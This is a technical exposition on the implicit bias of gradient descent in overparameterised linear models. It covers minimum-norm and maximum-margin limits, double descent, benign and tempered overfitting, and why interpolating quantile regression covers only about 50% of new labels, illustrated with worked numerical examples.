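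For gradient descent to reach the minimum-norm interpolator, the loss has to have its minimum at zero residual and nowhere else. Support vector regression doesn't meet this condition, because its loss ignores residuals smaller than a tolerance. In the one-point example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, a tolerance of 1 means that gradient descent stops once the prediction is between 4 and 6, and where it stops in that range depends on the step size.

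### The proof for pinball loss

Pinball loss has a kink at zero residual, so it has no gradient there. At that point, subgradient descent uses any slope between the slopes on the two sides. Bai and colleagues prove that with step sizes β/√k at step k, for any positive constant β, subgradient descent from zero leads to the minimum-norm interpolator. Their theorem is for upper quantiles, but the same argument applies to lower ones.

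Each training example contributes −τx to the subgradient if the model predicts too low, (1 − τ)x if it predicts too high, and a vector between the two if it fits exactly. These are all multiples of the input x, so the weights stay in the row space. The subgradient of the average loss has norm at most B, the largest norm of any training input.

The loss L then has to go to zero. Because L is convex and L(ŵ) = 0, each step of size η_k satisfies

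‖w_{k+1} − ŵ‖² ≤ ‖w_k − ŵ‖² − 2η_k L(w_k) + η_k² B²

The middle term on the right is progress towards ŵ, and the last term is the most that overshooting can add to the squared distance. With η_k = β/√k, the step sizes add up to about 2β√K after K steps, while their squares add up to only about β² ln K. If the loss stayed above some positive level, the total progress would eventually exceed the initial squared distance plus everything overshooting could add, which is impossible because a squared distance can't be negative.

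This shows that the loss gets small at some steps, but not that it is small at the last one. For that, Bai and colleagues use a known bound on the last iterate, valid from K = 3 onwards:

L(w_K) ≤ (‖ŵ‖² + 4B²β² ln K) / (2β√K)

The right-hand side tends to zero, so every limit of the weights fits the data exactly and lies in the row space, and only ŵ does both. The bound is loose. In the one-point example with β = 1, it is about 4.9 at step 100, more than the initial loss, and 0.14 at step one million.

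The actual runs get close much sooner. The table shows the weights for two nominal levels, again with β = 1.

| Steps | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 1.00) | (0.90, 1.80) |
| 2 | (0.85, 1.71) | (1.54, 3.07) |
| 10 | (0.93, 1.86) | (1.21, 2.41) |
| 100 | (0.98, 1.97) | (1.01, 2.03) |
| Limit | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |

With the true weights (1, 1) and the noise assumed earlier, the true median at (1, 2) is 3 and the true 90% quantile is about 5.56, but both runs end with a prediction of 5. The fitted model is the same whichever quantile the user asked for. Bai and colleagues show that its coverage is close to 50% when the noise is symmetric.

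Adding an intercept does not make the limit depend on τ, even though the true quantile differs from the median only by a constant. Bai and colleagues include an intercept as a weight on an extra feature that always equals 1. The one-point input then becomes (1, 2, 1), and the limit has weights (0.83, 1.67) and intercept 0.83 for every τ.

### Why a fixed step size only hovers

For squared, Huber and expectile loss, the gradient shrinks to zero with the residuals, so gradient descent converges with a small enough fixed step size. The slopes of absolute and pinball loss don't shrink with the residuals, so a fixed step size keeps moving the weights by a fixed amount and usually overshoots.

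With τ = 0.9 and a fixed step size of 0.3, the one-point run settles into a ten-step cycle. One step raises the prediction from 4.95 to 6.30, and nine smaller steps bring it back down. The prediction is above the label 90% of the time, so τ still has an effect, but the size of the gap between prediction and label depends on the step size. With a step size of 0.03, the cycle runs between 4.995 and 5.13, ten times closer to the label. The true quantile depends on the noise, and the gap contains no information about the noise.

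### Reweighting the examples

Modellers often give some training examples more weight than others, for instance to improve predictions for a group that is rare in the training data. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, show that for overparameterised linear models with squared loss, reweighting changes the path and speed of training but not the final fit, as long as all the residuals go to zero. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training with equal weights.) The final fit stays the same because a weight only rescales an example's gradient, which remains a multiple of the same input.

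The weights on the examples may even change during training. Distributionally robust optimisation, a popular family of methods, keeps raising the weight of the examples or groups that the model currently fits worst. Zhai and colleagues prove that the residuals still go to zero if each weight settles at a positive value and the step size is small enough. However, the model never has to fit an example whose weight is zero throughout training.

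Pinball loss is absolute loss with weight τ on the examples the model predicts too low and weight 1 − τ on those it predicts too high. Expectile loss weights squared loss in the same way. The nominal level τ affects training only through these weights, so the limit does not depend on it, for the same reason that it does not depend on group weights.

Zhai and colleagues illustrated the theorem with six images of handwritten digits (five 0s and one 1) and a linear model with 784 weights. Ordinary training, fixed group weights and a distributionally robust method all converged to the same weight vector. They then added a penalty on the squared distance from the starting weights. At a penalty strength of 0.1, the three methods still reached the same weights. At a strength of 10, the weights differed, but the training loss no longer reached zero.

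A similar trade-off provably holds for very wide neural networks with squared loss. If a penalised, reweighted network still has a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of an ordinarily trained network by at most a multiple of √ε, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the width grows. A penalty strong enough to make the example weights matter must therefore prevent a close fit to the training data.

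### Losses with no finite minimum

In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a linear model predicts the sign of w·x, so y(w·x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−y(w·x))), and the exponential loss is e^(−y(w·x)).

A data set is linearly separable if some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that the data are always separable when the training inputs are linearly independent. The minimum-norm fit ŵ then reproduces the labels, even if they are pure noise, so y(ŵ·x) = 1 on every example. Doubling any separating weight vector lowers the logistic loss on every example, so no finite weights minimise it.

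The weights therefore grow forever, and the useful question is in which direction. The margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. Let m be the shortest weight vector with y_i(m·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i. Its direction has the largest possible margin, and m is the solution of a classical method called the hard-margin support vector machine. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that after k steps

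w_k = m ln k + ρ_k

where the remainder ρ_k stays bounded for almost all data sets, and otherwise grows at most like ln ln k. The length of the weights grows without bound, while their direction converges to that of m. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes maximum margin as playing the same role for separable classification that minimum norm plays for linear regression.

The exponential loss leads to a maximum-margin solution because of how it weights examples. It scales each example's contribution to the gradient by e^(−y(w·x)). Suppose that y(w·x) is 1 for one example and 2 for another. The first example, which is nearer the boundary, then has e, or about 2.7, times as much influence as the second. If the weight vector grows tenfold in the same direction, the values become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Late in training, almost all of the gradient therefore comes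 from the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors. The direction of the weight vector becomes a combination of these examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the optimality condition for the maximum-margin problem.

The result holds from any starting point, unlike the one for squared loss. The null-space part of the start still survives, but it becomes negligible relative to the growing weights. This can take a very long time. Consider the one-point input (1, 2) with label +1, exponential loss and the start (2, −1), which lies in the null space. With infinitely small steps, the weights at training time t are

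(2, −1) + (1, 2) × ln(1 + 5t)/5

| Training time t | Loss | Weights | Angle to the maximum-margin direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (2, −1) | 90° |
| 10 | 0.02 | (2.79, 0.57) | 52° |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | (3.70, 2.41) | 30° |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | (5.08, 5.17) | 18° |
| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | (7.85, 10.70) | 10° |

Soudry and colleagues prove that after k steps the loss falls like 1/k, while the error in the direction of the weights usually falls only like 1/ln k. The maximum-margin theorem is therefore a weaker guide to a practical training run than the minimum-norm theorem, because the distance to the minimum-norm solution shrinks geometrically. The growth of the weights is a separate problem when the outputs are read as probabilities, because it pushes them towards 0 and 1.

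An intercept changes the limit slightly here too. If the modeller adds it as a feature that always equals 1, gradient descent maximises the margin in the extended space. Soudry and colleagues note that this penalises the intercept, whereas the usual support vector machine does not.

### How the loss interacts with the optimiser

Exponential loss makes the limit less sensitive to some details of training than squared loss does. Gunasekar and colleagues study steepest descent, which generalises gradient descent by letting the modeller choose the norm that measures step length. With squared loss, the end point can depend on the step size, and even infinitely small steps need not lead to the interpolator that is smallest in that norm. With exponential loss, the weights maximise the margin in the chosen norm from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough.

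This does not extend to every optimiser. AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, divides each coordinate's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that these sums stay finite under exponential loss, so the early gradients keep affecting the steps and the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size.

How fast the loss falls also matters. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which losses lead to the maximum-margin direction, and reweighting the data shows why some do not. Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label +1, and the first counts twice as much as the second in the loss. Under exponential loss, gradient descent from zero with infinitely small steps gives the weights ln(1 + 2t) and ln(1 + t) at time t. Their ratio is 1.27 at t = 10 and 1.05 at t = 10⁶, and it tends to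 1, as it would without reweighting. If the loss instead falls like 1/(y(w·x)) when y(w·x) is large, the ratio tends to the cube root of 2, about 1.26, so the reweighting has a permanent effect.

Zhai and colleagues prove the general result for logistic loss that reweighting examples leaves the maximum-margin direction unchanged if the weights converge to positive values. They list polynomially decaying losses as one way to make the weights affect the solution. Another is to divide the model's outputs inside the loss by a different constant for each class. Adding a different constant for each class doesn't affect the limit, because the constants become negligible as the outputs grow.

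In *How abundant are good interpolators?*, Chen and El Alaoui (2026) compared gradient descent on logistic loss with a classifier drawn at random from all those that separate the training data. They worked in the proportional regime, with many more parameters than examples and a fixed signal strength. All but an exponentially small fraction of the separating classifiers have nearly the same error on new data, and gradient descent achieves a lower error over a wide range of settings. Chen and El Alaoui find that good interpolating classifiers are abundant, as earlier work had argued, only if the signal gets stronger as the dimension grows.

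### When maximum margin and least squares agree

Squared loss can also train a classifier, by treating the labels +1 and −1 as numbers. Gradient descent from zero then gives the minimum-norm fit ŵ, for which ŵ·x equals the label y on every training example. The maximum-margin vector m is the shortest w that satisfies y(w·x) ≥ 1 on every example. Since ŵ also satisfies this condition, m is never longer than ŵ. The two are equal exactly when every training example is a support vector.

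*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (2021) relates the maximum-margin and minimum-norm solutions through their dual problems, which express the weights as a combination of the training inputs. The duals are identical except that the maximum-margin version requires non-negative coefficients on the products y_i x_i. The minimum-norm fit, ŵ = Xᵀz with z = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, therefore equals the maximum-margin solution m exactly when no z_i has the opposite sign to its label y_i.

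Suppose the inputs (1, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 2) both have the label +1. Then z = (2.5, −1), so the test fails. The minimum-norm fit is (0.5, −1, 0.5), which predicts 1 for both examples. The maximum-margin vector is (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Squared loss penalises the prediction of 2, so the minimum-norm fit uses the second feature to bring it down to 1. This adjustment would increase the logistic loss, which is lower when a correct prediction is larger.

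Had the inputs been perpendicular, XXᵀ would have been diagonal, every z_i would have had the sign of its label, and the two solutions would have been the same. Random inputs in very high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2020), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, use this to prove that if the features are independent standard normal numbers and

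d > 10 n ln n + n − 1

then every example is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n, for any labels that don't depend on the inputs. With 100 examples, this requires more than 4,700 features.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Muthukumar and colleagues also derive a sufficient condition for features with unequal variances, and their simulations show the solutions agreeing well outside it. For instance, with 529 examples and 12,167 features, every example became a support vector at settings where the theorem gives no guarantee. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, later broadened the conditions considerably and proved a nearly matching converse. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) continues this work for kernels and structured features.

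Where the solutions agree, squared and logistic loss lead in the limit to the same decision boundary, so they assign the same class to every new input. This fits older experiments that Muthukumar and colleagues cite. In a 2021 comparison across modern network architectures, squared loss performed about as well as the usual classification loss, and slightly better on most classification tasks. The theorem can't fully explain those results because it is about linear models.

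The agreement is only in the direction of the weights, not their size. Training with squared loss brings the outputs on the training examples to +1 and −1, while training with logistic loss makes them grow without bound in magnitude. A good classifier can also be a poor regression model, because classification uses only the sign of the output. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, fit both classification and regression labels with the minimum-norm rule and construct a case in which combining two sets of features makes classification accurate while regression remains poor.

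### With fewer parameters than examples

Losses that share a limit in the overparameterised case give different answers when the model can't fit every label. The simplest example is a model that predicts one constant. For the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, squared loss gives the mean, 4, and absolute loss gives the median, 3. Huber loss with a threshold of 1 also gives 3. At τ = 0.9, pinball loss gives 10 and expectile loss gives about 7.7. If the model instead has at least five features and the five inputs are linearly independent, all five losses lead to fitted values equal to the labels.

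Quantile regression relies on non-zero residuals. The constant that minimises pinball loss has a fraction τ of the labels below it, because at that point the gradient contributions from the labels above and below cancel. An interpolator's predictions equal the training labels, so no labels lie above or below them and this balance cannot place the predictions at the τ-quantile.

Logistic loss also behaves differently when the data are not separable. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, show that if every non-zero weight vector misclassifies some example, the loss has a single finite minimiser and gradient descent converges to it. For other data, they split the examples into a separable part and a remainder that can't be separated. The weights converge to a finite optimum on the remainder, while in the maximum-margin direction of the separable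 part they grow like ln k after k steps.

A logistic model can stop having a finite solution at fewer parameters than a regression model needs to interpolate. Fitting arbitrary labels exactly takes at least as many parameters as examples, but separating two classes can take fewer. *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide* cites a classical theorem by Cover showing that, under mild assumptions, the classes can be separated with high probability once d exceeds n/2. A logistic model with 60 parameters and 100 examples may therefore have no finite solution, although a regression model of the same size cannot interpolate arbitrary labels.

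The table lists what each loss estimates when there are many examples, and where gradient descent started from zero leads when the model is linear and the training inputs are linearly independent.

| Loss | Estimates when d is much smaller than n | Limit when d is larger than n | Does the norm stay finite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Mean | ŵ | Yes |
| Absolute | Median | ŵ, with shrinking steps | Yes |
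| Huber | Between mean and median, depending on δ | ŵ | Yes |
| Pinball | τ-quantile | ŵ for every τ, with shrinking steps | Yes |
| Expectile | τ-expectile | ŵ for every τ | Yes |
| Squared, with positive example weights | Mean, with more accuracy where the weights are large | ŵ | Yes |
| Logistic | Log-odds of the two classes | Direction of m | No, it grows like ln k |
| Exponential | Half the log-odds | Direction of m | No, it grows like ln k |
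| Logistic or exponential, with positive example weights | Log-odds (or half of them), shifted if the weights differ by class | Direction of m | No, it grows like ln k |

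## How large are the prediction errors of a minimum-norm fit?

The minimum-norm fit loses part of the signal and absorbs the noise in the training labels. Substituting y = Xw\* + ε into the formula for ŵ shows both effects:

ŵ − w\* = −Πw\* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε

Here Π = I − Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹X projects a vector onto the null space of X. The lost signal Πw\* is the part of w\* that has no effect on the training labels, and the minimum-norm fit sets this part to zero. The vector Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε is the shortest weight vector that reproduces the noise.

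In the one-point example, with true weights (1, 1) and a noise term of 2, the lost signal is (0.4, −0.2) and the absorbed noise is (0.4, 0.8), so the fitted weights differ from the true weights by (0, 1). If the features are standardised, meaning independent with mean zero and variance 1, the excess error is the squared length of this difference. The lost signal and absorbed noise are perpendicular, so their squared lengths, 0.2 and 0.8, add up to the excess error of 1.

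### The formula for standardised features

For independent standardised features in the proportional regime, Hastie and colleagues prove that when γ is above 1 the excess error tends to

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1)

The term r²(1 − 1/γ) is the lost signal. The row space has n of the d dimensions and is randomly oriented, so on average it contains a fraction n/d = 1/γ of the squared length of w\*, and the null space contains the rest.

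The term σ²/(γ − 1) is the absorbed noise, and a geometric argument gives its size. To reproduce the noise in one label without changing the other training predictions, the weights must move along the part of that input perpendicular to all the other inputs. If this part has length D, a noise term ε requires a move of length |ε|/D. The other inputs leave about d − n dimensions free, so D² is about d − n. The noise terms are independent, so the expected squared lengths of the n moves add up to nσ²/(d − n), which is σ²/(γ − 1).

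The table gives the result for noise variance σ² = 1 and two signal strengths.

| γ | Lost signal, r² = 1 | Absorbed noise | Excess error, r² = 1 | Excess error, r² = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 10.36 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 3.71 |
| All weights set to zero | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

When r² = 1, the fit has a larger error at every γ above 1 than a model with all weights set to zero. Its error of 1.01 at γ = 10 is much lower than 10.09, but the model has learned little. The squared length of ŵ tends to r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1), which is only 0.21 at γ = 10, so the fit is close to zero. When the signal is stronger, at r² = 4, the fit has a smaller error than zero weights once γ exceeds 4/3, and its error is lowest at γ = 2.

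With the noise in the new label added, the expected squared prediction error at γ = 2 and r² = 1 is 2.5.

### Double descent

Below the interpolation threshold, least squares loses no signal to a null space, and its excess error tends to σ²γ/(1 − γ). With σ² = 1, this is 1 at γ = 0.5 and 9 at γ = 0.9, and it grows without bound as γ approaches 1. As the model grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold and then falls again above it. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

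The error peaks when d is close to n because each training input then lies almost entirely in the span of the others. Only its short component perpendicular to that span is left for fitting the noise in its label, so the weights must change a lot. Extra features lengthen this component, so fitting the noise changes the weights less as the model grows.

The formula reproduces the peak and the second descent but not the first descent, because it assumes the model includes every relevant feature. If small models leave out relevant features, adding some of them reduces the error at first. Hastie and colleagues show that in this case the lowest error can occur beyond the threshold, provided the signal is strong enough and the omitted part is large enough. They also study features that are noisy measurements of a few underlying variables. Each new feature then adds information about those variables,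 and for natural parameter choices the error keeps falling as γ grows. With standardised features and nothing omitted, the lowest error always occurs below the threshold.

The peak and second descent also appear when the noise is much worse. Werner (2026), in *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, simulated 50 training examples with 20 relevant features and up to several thousand features in total. In the contaminated runs, 10% to 50% of the examples had outliers of size 100 in the label or some of the features. The minimum-norm interpolator still showed double descent on clean test data, and with enough features it beat several methods designed to resist outliers. Some of this advantage may come from shrinkage, since a fit with thousands of nearly independent features is close to zero whatever the labels are.

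### Benign overfitting

With standardised features, the excess error can't vanish if there is both signal and noise, because the lost signal vanishes only as γ approaches 1 and the absorbed noise only as γ goes to infinity. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Bizeul, 2026) makes the same point about high-dimensional features of equal variance, and notes that accuracy therefore depends heavily on some directions having much more variance than others.

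Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions, which together form the spectrum. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, define two effective ranks for what is left of the spectrum after the k strongest directions:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i) / μ_{k+1}

R_k = (Σ_{i>k} μ_i)² / Σ_{i>k} μ_i²

The rank r_k is unrelated to the signal length r. Both ranks measure how many directions the remainder effectively has. If m directions remain with equal variance, both ranks are m, and if one direction has nearly all the remaining variance, both are close to 1.

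Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a fixed constant. When k\* is a small enough fraction of n, Bartlett and colleagues prove that the absorbed noise contributes an excess error of

σ²(k\*/n + n/R_{k\*})

up to constant factors. The part k\*/n is the usual cost of estimating k\* weights from n examples, and n/R_{k\*} is the cost of fitting the remaining noise with the weak directions. With the largest variance scaled to 1 and the length of w\* bounded, overfitting is benign if

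r₀/n → 0, k\*/n → 0 and n/R_{k\*} → 0

The total variance of the inputs must be small compared with n, there must be few strong directions, and the weak directions must far outnumber the examples and be not too unequal. The excess error then tends to zero even though the model reproduces every noisy label. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) relaxes the first condition, on r₀, for Gaussian data, so that only the variance in the weak directions has to be small compared with n.

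One spectrum that meets the condition has 10 directions of variance 1 and N = n² weak directions of variance 10/N. The total variance is always 20, k\* is 10 for large n, and n/R_{k\*} is 1/n, so all three ratios tend to zero as n grows. With n = 1,000 and only 100,000 weak directions, k\*/n and n/R_{k\*} are both 0.01, so noise adds roughly 0.02σ² to the prediction error. Each input's component in the weak directions has a squared length of about 10 and is almost perpendicular to those of the other inputs. The model can therefore use this component to fit the noise in that input's label with almost no effect on predictions elsewhere.

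The spectrum μ_k = 1/k² fails because k\*/n does not tend to zero as n grows. The variances after the k-th sum to about 1/k, so r_k is about k and reaches bn only when k is about bn.

Bartlett and colleagues find that very few fixed, infinite spectra are benign. Among those of the form k^(−α) ln^(−β)(k + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign. At β = 2, both k\*/n and n/R_{k\*} fall only about as fast as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand examples to a million only halves the error due to noise. Benign overfitting is much easier to achieve when the dimension is finite but grows faster than n.

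Interpolators with slightly more than the minimum norm can also predict well. For Gaussian data, Koehler and colleagues bound the loss of every interpolator up to a given norm, and the bound grows with the square of that norm. In the benign case, an interpolator with a norm 10% larger than that of ŵ therefore has an expected squared error of at most about 1.21σ² in the limit, compared with σ² for ŵ. The bound also covers training runs whose initial weights are close to zero but not exactly zero.

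The prediction error can also depend on which norm the interpolator minimises. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) prove in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that benign overfitting is possible for every ℓp norm with p above 1, including ℓ∞, given suitable spectra and independent features, which need not be Gaussian. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting for the ℓ1 norm with Gaussian features, but it can fail when the features are suitably scaled random signs. The excess error can then grow at least as fast as σ² ln n.

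### Tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Many interpolators fall between nearly optimal and useless. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods by how their expected error changes as the number of examples grows.

| Type | Limit of the excess error | Linear regression example |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Zero | 10 strong directions and n² weak ones |
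| Tempered | A positive constant | Standardised features at γ = 2, or the spectrum 1/k² |
| Catastrophic | Infinity | Standardised features with γ approaching 1 |

Mallinar and colleagues show that when the spectrum falls like k^(−α) with α above 1, the excess error from fitting noise approaches (α − 1)σ² as the sample grows. At α = 2 this limit is σ², so the expected squared prediction error is twice what it would be with the true weights. The neural tangent kernels of fully connected networks with the standard ReLU activation have spectra of this type. Interpolation with a Gaussian kernel, whose spectrum falls much faster, is catastrophic, meaning that its error grows without bound as the sample grows.

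Mallinar and colleagues also trained a wide residual network to tell animals from vehicles in small photographs after flipping some of the training labels. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above the optimum as the training set grew, which is tempered behaviour. Networks that stopped training early were benign. These 2022 experiments used image classifiers of the time, but the theory gives a general reason not to expect benign overfitting by default: when the dimension is fixed, it requires narrow conditions on the spectrum.

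### The distribution of the fitted weights

An average error does not describe how the errors are distributed. Han and Xu (2026), in *The Distribution of Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolators*, show that in the proportional regime ŵ behaves like a ridge estimator in a simpler problem, where the modeller observes each component of the signal directly with normal noise. The ridge penalty τ in that problem is positive although the original fit has none. It solves

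Σ_i μ_i/(μ_i + τ) = n

For standardised features the solution is τ = γ − 1. Across the whole vector, the fitted weights then look like

ŵ_j ≈ w\*_j/γ + e_j

where the e_j are normal with mean zero and variance [r²(γ − 1)/γ² + σ²/(γ − 1)]/d. With r² = σ² = 1 and γ = 2, the fit halves the true weights and adds errors of variance 1.25/d. Halving contributes 0.25 to the excess error and the random errors contribute 1.25, which adds up to the 1.5 in the table. Part of the random error comes from the signal, because the fit spreads some of each true weight over the others.

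The equation for τ also explains why the fit predicts well in the benign example. With 1,000 examples, 10 directions of variance 1 and 100,000 of variance 0.0001, τ is about 0.01, so the fit shrinks the strong weights by only 1%. The weak directions act like a mild ridge penalty on the strong ones. Bartlett and colleagues' bounds reflect the same effect up to unspecified constants, whereas Han and Xu's description is exact to leading order and also holds for non-Gaussian features with light tails.

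### Rare large errors

For a given set of training inputs with standardised features, the expected absorbed noise is

(σ²/n) Σ_i 1/λ_i

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/n. A single eigenvalue near zero can make this sum very large. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, work out how often that happens.

With n and d fixed, they prove that the probability of an excess error more than t above the lost signal falls like

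t^(−(d − n + 1)/2)

for large t. The exponent comes from the perpendicular length D. The sum above also equals σ² Σ_i 1/D_i², where D_i is the distance from the i-th input to the span of the others. That span leaves d − n + 1 dimensions free, and the chance that a random point comes within a small distance a of it is proportional to a^(d − n + 1). An error above t requires some D_i of order 1/√t or less, which gives the stated power of t.

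With one example and two features, the exponent is 1. If the input has independent standard normal entries and σ² = 4, the absorbed noise exceeds 100 in about 2% of training sets and 1,000 in about 0.2%, and its average over training sets is infinite. With 100 examples and 110 features, the exponent is 5.5, so errors ten times as large are over 300,000 times rarer.

Zhu and Lu checked the predicted tail exponent in simulations that correspond to 6 examples with 6, 7, 9 or 11 features. With Gaussian features, the estimated exponents were 0.495, 1.014, 2.105 and 3.290, compared with predictions of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The match is worst for the fastest-falling tail, where even 200,000 simulated data sets contain few extreme cases. In the most extreme cases, the smallest eigenvalue accounted for nearly all of the error.

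When n and d grow together, the probability that the error exceeds its limit by any fixed amount is exp(−Θ(n log n)), meaning that the exponent is of order n log n. To leading order it is

exp(−½(γ − 1) n ln n)

For ridge regression with a fixed penalty, the probability is exp(−Ω(n²)). The difference comes from how many eigenvalues must be unusual. Without a penalty, a single eigenvalue of size 1/n is enough, because it adds σ² to the error. With a ridge penalty a, the term 1/λ_i becomes λ_i/(λ_i + a)², which never exceeds 1/(4a). Each eigenvalue then adds at most σ²/(4an) of absorbed noise, so a fixed increase in error requires a sizeable share of the n eigenvalues to shift together.

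These rates differ greatly, but both probabilities can be negligible. At n = 100 and γ = 2, the leading term for the unpenalised fit is about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. At γ = 1.1 it is about 10⁻¹⁰, and corrections to the leading term can matter at this sample size. The practical risk is greatest when the data set is small or d is close to n. Zhu and Lu also assume independent entries with a smooth enough distribution. Real data may contain near-duplicate inputs far more often than this assumption implies, and two near-duplicates with different labels produce the short perpendicular part that causes large errors.

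Choosing another interpolator does not remove this risk. Any exact fit w satisfies X(w − w\*) = ε, so the row-space part of its error w − w\* is always the same absorbed noise, Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. The null-space part is perpendicular to that noise and can't cancel it. In the one-point example, the best possible exact fit is (1.4, 1.8), which recovers all the lost signal but still has an excess error of 0.8.

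For standardised features, σ²/(γ − 1) is thus a lower bound on the expected error of every exact linear interpolator in the proportional regime, including minimum-ℓ1 fits and the end points of mirror descent. Zhu and Lu's lower bounds on the probability of large errors also apply to all these interpolators. The matching upper bounds cover only the minimum-norm fit, so other interpolators may have large errors more often.

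## What coverage do quantiles and intervals have when the model interpolates?

Gradient descent from zero on pinball loss leads to the minimum-norm interpolator at every quantile level τ. If the noise is symmetric, this fit covers only about 50% of new labels, whether the target is the 80%, 90% or 99% quantile.

### The 50% theorem

Bai and colleagues prove this for independent standard normal inputs and for noise that is symmetric about zero and has light tails. The model has an intercept, which starts at zero like the other weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, the fitted quantile satisfies

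|coverage − ½| ≤ C(r + σ) √(ln(1/δ)/d)

Here r is the length of the true weight vector, and C depends only on the highest value of the noise density. Coverage in this theorem is conditional on the training set.

The bound does not depend on τ, and it shrinks as d grows. If n and d grow together, coverage therefore approaches 50% rather than the nominal level. At τ = 0.9, the shortfall stays near 40 percentage points however large the data set.

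The theorem also requires d to be large enough compared with n. The appendix gives this condition as n ≥ C₀(d + ln(1/δ)), which appears to swap n and d. As printed, it would require many examples per parameter, and the model could not interpolate. The proof uses d ≥ C(n + ln(1/δ)) for some constant C. In the main text of the conference version, Bai and colleagues also state the result for d/n above a constant, up to logarithmic factors.

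### A small intercept and a symmetric error

A new label is w\*·x + ε, and the model predicts ŵ·x + b, where b is the fitted intercept. The label falls below the prediction exactly when

ε ≤ (ŵ − w\*)·x + b

Let V be the squared length of ŵ − w\*, which for standardised features is the excess error due to the weights. For a standard normal input, the term (ŵ − w\*)·x is normal with mean zero and variance V. If F(t) is the probability that the noise is at most t, then

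coverage = average of F(√V·G + b) over a standard normal G

Suppose first that b is zero. The noise and the error from the weights are independent and both symmetric about zero, so their difference is also symmetric about zero and is negative half the time. Coverage is therefore exactly 50% whatever V is, so a fit with large errors has the same coverage as one with small errors.

It remains to show that b is small. The formula for the minimum-norm interpolator gives

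b = 1ᵀ(XXᵀ + 11ᵀ)⁻¹y

where 1 is a column of n ones. When d is much larger than n, XXᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix, and b is close to n/(d + n) times the average training label. That average is itself of order √((r² + σ²)/n), because the labels have mean zero. The intercept is therefore of order √n/d, which is at most 1/√d when d is at least n. An intercept of size b changes coverage by at most b times the peak of the noise density, and this gives the theorem.

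With n = 100, d = 1,000 and r = σ = 1, a typical intercept is about 0.013, which changes coverage by at most about half a percentage point. Matching the true 90% quantile would require an intercept of 1.28. The minimum-norm criterion does not favour such a value, because the constant feature is only one of 1,001 features available to fit the labels.

A symmetry argument that is not in the paper covers the range where d is only slightly larger than n. If we reverse the sign of every training input and every noise term, the labels and the intercept change sign but the weights ŵ stay the same. Coverage of 50% plus some amount then becomes 50% minus the same amount. Because the two training sets are equally likely, average coverage over training sets is exactly 50% whenever the model interpolates. We need the condition on d only to show that coverage for individual training sets stays close to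 this average.

### Consequences for intervals and offsets

Bai and colleagues do not state the following consequences, but each takes only a few steps from the theorem or its proof.

A common way to build a 90% prediction interval is to train one model for the 5% quantile and another for the 95% quantile. If both start at zero and interpolate, they converge to the same weights. The interval then has zero width at every input, so it has zero probability of covering a new label with continuous noise.

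In the one-point example, with input (1, 2) and label 5, the interval between the fitted quantiles for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.9 shrinks towards zero width as training continues. With step size 1/√k at step k, the interval at the training input runs from 2.5 to 6.0 after 10 steps and from 4.8 to 5.1 after 100 steps, and both ends converge to 5. If the true weights are (1, 1) and σ = 2, the true central 80% interval there runs from 0.4 to 5.6. An interval from a model that has not finished training can therefore look reasonable, but its width depends on when training stopped.

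The "naive" intervals built from training residuals also have zero width. Barber and colleagues simulated them for the minimum-norm fit with 100 examples, up to 200 standard normal features, r² = 10 and σ² = 1. Coverage was zero whenever there were 100 or more features.

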